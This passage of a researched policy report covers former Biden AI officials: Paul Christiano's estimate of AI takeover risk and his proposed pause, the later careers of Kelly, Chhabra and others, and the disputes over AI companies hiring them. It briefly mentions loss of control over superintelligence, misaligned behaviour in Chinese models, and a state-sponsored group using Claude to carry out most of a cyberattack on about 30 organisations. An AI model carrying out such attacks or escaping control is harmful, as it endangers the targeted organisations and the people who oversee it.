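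A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the companies slow down. His overall estimate for the coming year seems to have risen since September, though a rough comparison with 10% and 1% could cover a wide range. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Christiano has said that his numbers express personal beliefs and do not come from a model.

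His main proposal, which he made to Patel, is that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Better security would take at least months, and perhaps six to 12. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed to one.

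Buchanan worries about such theft mainly because it spares a rival the cost of training. Christiano worries that it would take away the option of slowing down, because if a company stopped after noticing that its models were becoming dangerous, a rival with a stolen copy could carry on. Christiano values a lead over China mainly because it gives the leader time to be careful, whereas Buchanan would use that time to deploy AI in defence and intelligence.

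Even a careful leader would have to solve alignment. Christiano told Patel that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution during the period of rapid progress, which means relying on them just when they are becoming hardest to supervise. This seems the weakest part of his plan, and it makes his case for buying time beforehand more persuasive.

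### Tabassi and Raimondo

Tabassi left NIST for Brookings, a think tank in Washington. Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January that she would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative from 10 March. Brookings' *Elham Tabassi* page lists her as the initiative's director and describes her focus as preparing people and society for a future shaped by AI.

She was a career civil servant who had joined NIST in 1999 as a laboratory scientist. She invented a way of measuring the quality of fingerprint images that became a global standard, and was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that many organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. When she joined Brookings, she spoke of responsible development and frameworks for governing AI. Her approach suits harms that engineers can measure and reduce step by step,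 whereas Christiano, who worked at the same small institute, thinks the most important failure could be irreversible.

Raimondo now co-leads RAISE US, a nonprofit that wants workers to retrain for an economy in which AI does more of the work. It is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both partnered with RAISE US, and that the group was working with Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, on an AI-run careers site.

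The watchdog accuses RAISE US of asking workers to accept that AI will displace them, and counts it among industry-backed groups. AI companies would prefer to debate retraining rather than whether they should be allowed to replace so many people. But workers who lose their jobs will need new skills no matter who pays for the courses, so the better test of RAISE US is whether its trainees find work. Raimondo's cooling-off period covers only contacts with federal officials, so it does not prevent her from working with a state governor.

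Misuse is the one danger the two administrations largely agree on. Christiano's team tested models for abilities of national security concern, and Lutnick kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons on the centre's list. Sullivan's warning about extremely lethal weapons also concerned misuse. The administrations agree much less about loss of control, which would justify slowing the whole industry, or about lost jobs, which call for policies a testing centre cannot provide.

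### The specialists below them

The senior officials expected to leave when Biden did, but many of the AI specialists they had recruited did not expect to. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had made it a priority to hire these specialists, probably more than a thousand of them, to build the government's capacity to handle AI.

The reversal began within weeks. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 21 February 2025) described a reported decision to fire all probationary employees at NIST, including experts working on the CHIPS Act. Probationary employees are mostly people in their first year or two in a federal job, and agencies can dismiss them more easily than established staff. Many of the people hired in the surge would still have been on probation. Frazier argued that the layoffs would weaken the government's AI expertise and probably delay Trump's own goals for the technology.

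A plan for one agency cannot show how many of Buchanan's thousand recruits have left. But the testing centre's later history supports Frazier's concern, since it has lost two directors and other staff while the models it tests have become far more capable. Money alone would not fix this quickly, because new recruits need time to learn how to evaluate frontier models and how to work with the agencies that use the results.

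### Planning for 2028

Some former officials are preparing for the next Democratic administration. On 17 July 2026 Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* reported the launch of the American Innovation Policy Forum, which aims to define a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. Former senior White House and regulatory officials from the Biden and Obama administrations will advise the forum and its fellows.

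Roark's first example was a data centre in Utah that developers announced and then scaled back. He said that in the month it was proposed, the governor had asked residents to save water during a heat wave. Sullivan, Buchanan and Christiano hardly mention local complaints like this in their arguments, but these complaints are driving much of what Democrats do about AI, including moratoriums on new data centres. They also conflict with Buchanan's plan to speed up permits and power connections for AI companies.

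The forum plans to hold listening sessions around the country and use them to develop a national framework for regulating AI as a whole. Its fellows were due to start briefing lawmakers in the autumn of 2026.

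## Officials hired by AI companies, and the dispute over it

Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, two of Biden's most senior AI officials, joined Anthropic within months of leaving government. Trump's advisers criticised the company for hiring them. A left-wing watchdog has found more than 100 former Biden officials in the AI industry and wants the next Democratic president to keep them out of senior posts. Neither group of critics has shown that an official favoured a future employer while in office, but the watchdog explains more convincingly what the companies hope to gain.

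### Elizabeth Kelly

Before her year at the AI Safety Institute, Kelly advised Biden on economic policy at the White House. Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, calls her a driving force behind the administration's domestic AI policy. Insurance Journal reported that when she left the institute in February 2025, she wrote on LinkedIn that its future was bright.

By the end of May Kelly was at Anthropic, where she became head of Beneficial Deployments. According to Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, the team works on global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, the areas where the company thinks AI can soon do the most good. She still held the post that December, when she wrote in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025) that the company had worked with over 100 organisations.

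Kelly's move to Anthropic is awkward because the testing body she led had agreed to test models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Her new job isn't lobbying, and she had no power to fine or license Anthropic, since the agreements were voluntary. The law very probably bars her for life from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf about its agreement, but it does not stop her from explaining to colleagues how government testers think.

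### Tarun Chhabra

Chhabra's new job is much closer to his old one. He had joined Anthropic by the end of May 2025 and is its head of national security policy. The Revolving Door Project still listed him there in August 2026. He is also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (September 2025), he said he preferred the term "transformative capabilities" to AGI and expected them within three years. He argued that even people who put the chance at only 60% or 70% should prepare now. He gave hacking as an example of a present danger, citing an Anthropic demonstration suggesting that someone could repeat the huge data theft from the credit agency Equifax for less than 50 cents in AI usage.

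He divides the competition with China into the same three contests as Buchanan does. He worries most about the contest to put AI to use, because China has far more factories and shipyards in which to use powerful AI once it arrives.

Chhabra, who had coordinated the Biden administration's technology policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he said on Anthropic's behalf that the administration had not taken action "decisive or rapid enough" to keep and extend America's lead. His most specific criticism was that Biden's agreements on chip-making equipment with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan came too late and covered too little to prevent China from stockpiling.

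He did not think the controls had failed. He said the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies were probably having about 100 times as many manufactured. He asked senators to consider how close the race would be if China had the chips as well as its engineers and electricity. China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added.

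Chhabra made four recommendations:

- Refuse to sell China any chips close in performance to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the H200.
- Persuade allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment, and extend the limits to parts and servicing.
- Stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely, and consider barring them from the best American models.
- Agree with allies on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", starting with safety tests before release and published results.

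He lost the first argument within weeks, when the Trump administration reopened H200 sales in January. The November 2026 BIS rule addresses part of his third argument.

In his statement, Chhabra barely discusses loss of control, the danger that most concerns Christiano. He mentions misaligned behaviour as one of several risks of Chinese models, whose makers rarely publish tests for it. He gives much more space to a case of misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic caught what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

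Chhabra told ChinaTalk in September that "of course" his team could have done more, and faster. Trump's AI adviser publicly attacked Anthropic after that interview, and seven weeks after the attack Chhabra criticised Biden in testimony to a Republican Senate. His earlier remarks make it less likely that he criticised Biden to please the Republicans. In the interview, but not in his testimony, he also gave a reason his team hadn't done more, which was that officials had to weigh national security against the interests of industry.

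On 17 February 2026 he testified again, to a commission that advises Congress on China. In *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*, Chhabra (2026) called India the most important "swing state" in the technology competition. He had helped launch a technology partnership with India while at the NSC. He said India had only one chip factory under construction, compared with more than 40 in China, and he wanted the United States to help India make the kinds of chips whose production is unlikely to return to America. He also argued that selling to 1.4 billion Indians would earn American companies the revenue they need to compete with Chinese ones.

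Anthropic is one of the companies that could benefit. The testimony's title page lists only Chhabra's Hoover affiliation, as does the agenda in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (2026). But the commission's biography of him listed both his Hoover and Anthropic jobs, so he did not hide the connection.

### The watchdog's count

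The widest search for such moves is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). It listed 98 senior officials at its launch on 3 August and over 100 a week later. The group's 12 August newsletter gave figures for the main employers.

| Company | Officials found | Examples and their work under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz (CHIPS office), Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker (defence) |
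| Anthropic | 14 | Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee (NSC), Joel Meyer (homeland security) |
| Meta | 9 | Molly Montgomery, Alicia Romano and Steven Schram (State Department) |
| Palantir | 3 | Thomas Puppi (defence), Jared Lang (homeland security) |

Several of these people do work closely related to their old jobs. Dwyer oversaw the building of a $39 billion portfolio of chip investments, and Schwartz ran the CHIPS office's national security division. At OpenAI, Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official for special operations, leads national security partnerships with the government, and Baker works on national security policy. At Anthropic, Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, runs sales to civilian agencies.

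The researchers searched for former Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by title and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. Because they did not count officials who went elsewhere, the list cannot show what share of Biden's senior officials joined the industry.

The group also defines the industry broadly, counting chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies and investors. The four companies in the table account for only 48 of the hundred or so names. During the first week, the group added investment firms to a category that had covered only venture capital. This change may explain part of the rise from 98. Many of the officials also had little to do with AI policy. Montgomery, for instance, worked on European affairs and is now a director of public policy at Meta.

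The companies recruit from both parties. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Jessica Schumer, an Obama administration veteran and daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, to handle policy in the Northeast. It also hired Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican, for the Southeast.

### David Sacks and "regulatory capture"

Trump's staff were complaining about Anthropic's hires by the spring of 2025. A source told Albergotti that officials at a White House meeting lamented the company's lobbying and mentioned Kelly and Chhabra by name. Anthropic was then urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. It declined to comment on the complaints. Its policy staff also included people who had worked for Republicans, such as the lobbyist Mary Croghan.

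In October David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, publicly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules serve the regulated companies rather than the public. A company might achieve it by frightening politicians into passing safety laws that it can afford to obey but smaller rivals cannot. Sacks also said that Anthropic wanted to bring in regulation through Democratic states such as California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

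Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reports that he listed what the company and the administration had in common: federal contracts, support for Trump's AI action plan and a preference for one national standard over many state laws. He added that Anthropic had hired senior officials from Trump's side too.

This was a good answer to the charge of partisanship, but The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job in June, then called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked for Obama. Anthropic has since spent money to win over Republicans. In the first half of 2026 it paid outside lobbyists $1.54 million, some of it to a firm with links to Trump, and gave $250,000 to an association of Republican attorneys general.

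But Amodei's list does not disprove the charge of capture, since a company can bend rules in its favour under either party. The policies Anthropic asks for are a better test. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had done so. He then asked Congress to consider a similar restriction for the whole industry, which would make Anthropic's competitors give up business that Anthropic had already given up.

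Sacks could reasonably call that self-interested, but Chhabra was restricting China's access to American technology for years before Anthropic paid him to argue for it, and the proposal follows directly from his view of the Chinese government. Anthropic would also keep losing Chinese customers under it. I'd expect him to give the same advice if he worked at a think tank.

The conflict grew much worse in February 2026, over a different matter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without the limits in Anthropic's usage policy. After months of negotiation, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Chhabra had told the Senate less than three months earlier that the military needed the best models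 from every American laboratory.

Sacks brought up the hires again on 1 March, in response to a 2024 video in which Marc Andreessen accused the Biden administration of trying to centralise control of AI. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, Sacks wrote "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work" and answered "Anthropic". His post drew nearly 60 million views.

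He was right about Kelly and Chhabra, and partly right about Buchanan, who advised the company while working as a professor. He was wrong about most of the others. Sullivan, McGuire, Khan and Tabassi all went to universities or think tanks, and OpenAI has hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic has. The known cause of the break with the Pentagon was a disagreement over the terms of use. My guess is that resentment of the hires may have made that disagreement harder to settle.

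Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks had left the White House earlier that year for the president's science and technology council. By then, concern at the Treasury about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks had helped reopen talks with the company.

### Buchanan's salary and Collin Burns

Some Republicans think Anthropic's allies influenced policy from inside the Biden White House, well before anyone took a job at the company. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents on how Buchanan came to work at the White House. Jason Matheny, a White House official who had founded Georgetown's CSET research centre, recruited him in 2021 under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed the university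 every month.

The suspicion is based on indirect financial ties between CSET and Anthropic. Almost all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements allowed AI companies to shape policy from the inside.

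The documents establish the arrangement and the funding, but not that Moskovitz or Anthropic asked Buchanan for anything. The newspaper pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them, and Buchanan's views on computing power predate Anthropic. Taxpayers also covered the salary in the end. Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule, reported only to Biden and senior White House staff, and used a law that Trump has also used to hire AI experts.

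The Trump administration made a similar appointment, then reversed it. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the testing centre that Kelly once led. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that the department had chosen Chris Fall instead. Officials thanked Burns and said only that they had decided to go in another direction.

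Accounts differ on whether Burns ever started the job. Mitchell wrote that Burns was still going through the hiring process. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he had been asked to resign as director. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns was removed four days into the job, and that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was the reason (Khanna, 2026). This seems likely, given that the government had called the company a security risk only weeks earlier, but the department has not confirmed it.

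### The criticism from the left

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, also opposes these hires, but while Sacks thinks former Biden officials want too much regulation, it fears they will return to government wanting too little. It says AI companies are spending millions on friendly candidates in both parties, and it sees the hiring of Democrats as part of the same effort to have allies whichever party is in power. It therefore wants a future Democratic administration to keep anyone who took such a job out of high-level posts, especially in AI policy and purchasing.

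The group accepts that Trump's cuts forced some career officials to look for work, but says that the private sector offers plenty of jobs outside AI and that choosing to help AI companies gain political power is revealing. This inference about motive is harsh for someone like Kelly, whose team works with charities. It is a much better fit for the people who sell to the government or work on policy.

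The watchdog also tracks the industry's influence on Trump, including that of the venture capitalists who joined his administration. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the group's view that the president's science council lets technology investors lobby without hiring lobbyists. Andreessen and Sacks both sit on that council.

The main argument against its proposal is that the government needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that people with technical depth who can also handle policy are very hard to find. A strict ban on industry veterans might have kept Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, out of the AI Safety Institute.

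Recusal is a milder remedy, but it can exclude an official from a whole area of work, as Christiano's withdrawal from all model evaluations shows. The watchdog's rule seems more practical than recusal for top jobs in AI policy and purchasing, where an official would constantly make decisions about a former employer. The rule makes less sense for technical staff.

### Research on revolving doors

Economists have found evidence for both worries in other fields. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Favours of this sort would justify talk of capture. Researchers can measure leniency among examiners because they decide many similar cases, but Kelly's institute made agreements with two companies, too few for such a comparison.

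In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied what clients pay former officials for. They compared the incomes of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator before and after that senator left office. Income fell by 24% immediately after the senator left. The lobbyists still had their knowledge of policy, but their connection to the senator had lost most of its value, so clients had been paying partly for access.

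By that measure, Biden's officials were poor hires in 2025. Their former bosses had left office, and the new White House held their hiring against Anthropic. The company must have wanted them mostly for their knowledge, or for contacts that would become valuable again under a Democratic president. Both explanations are plausible, and the Revolving Door Project worries about the second.
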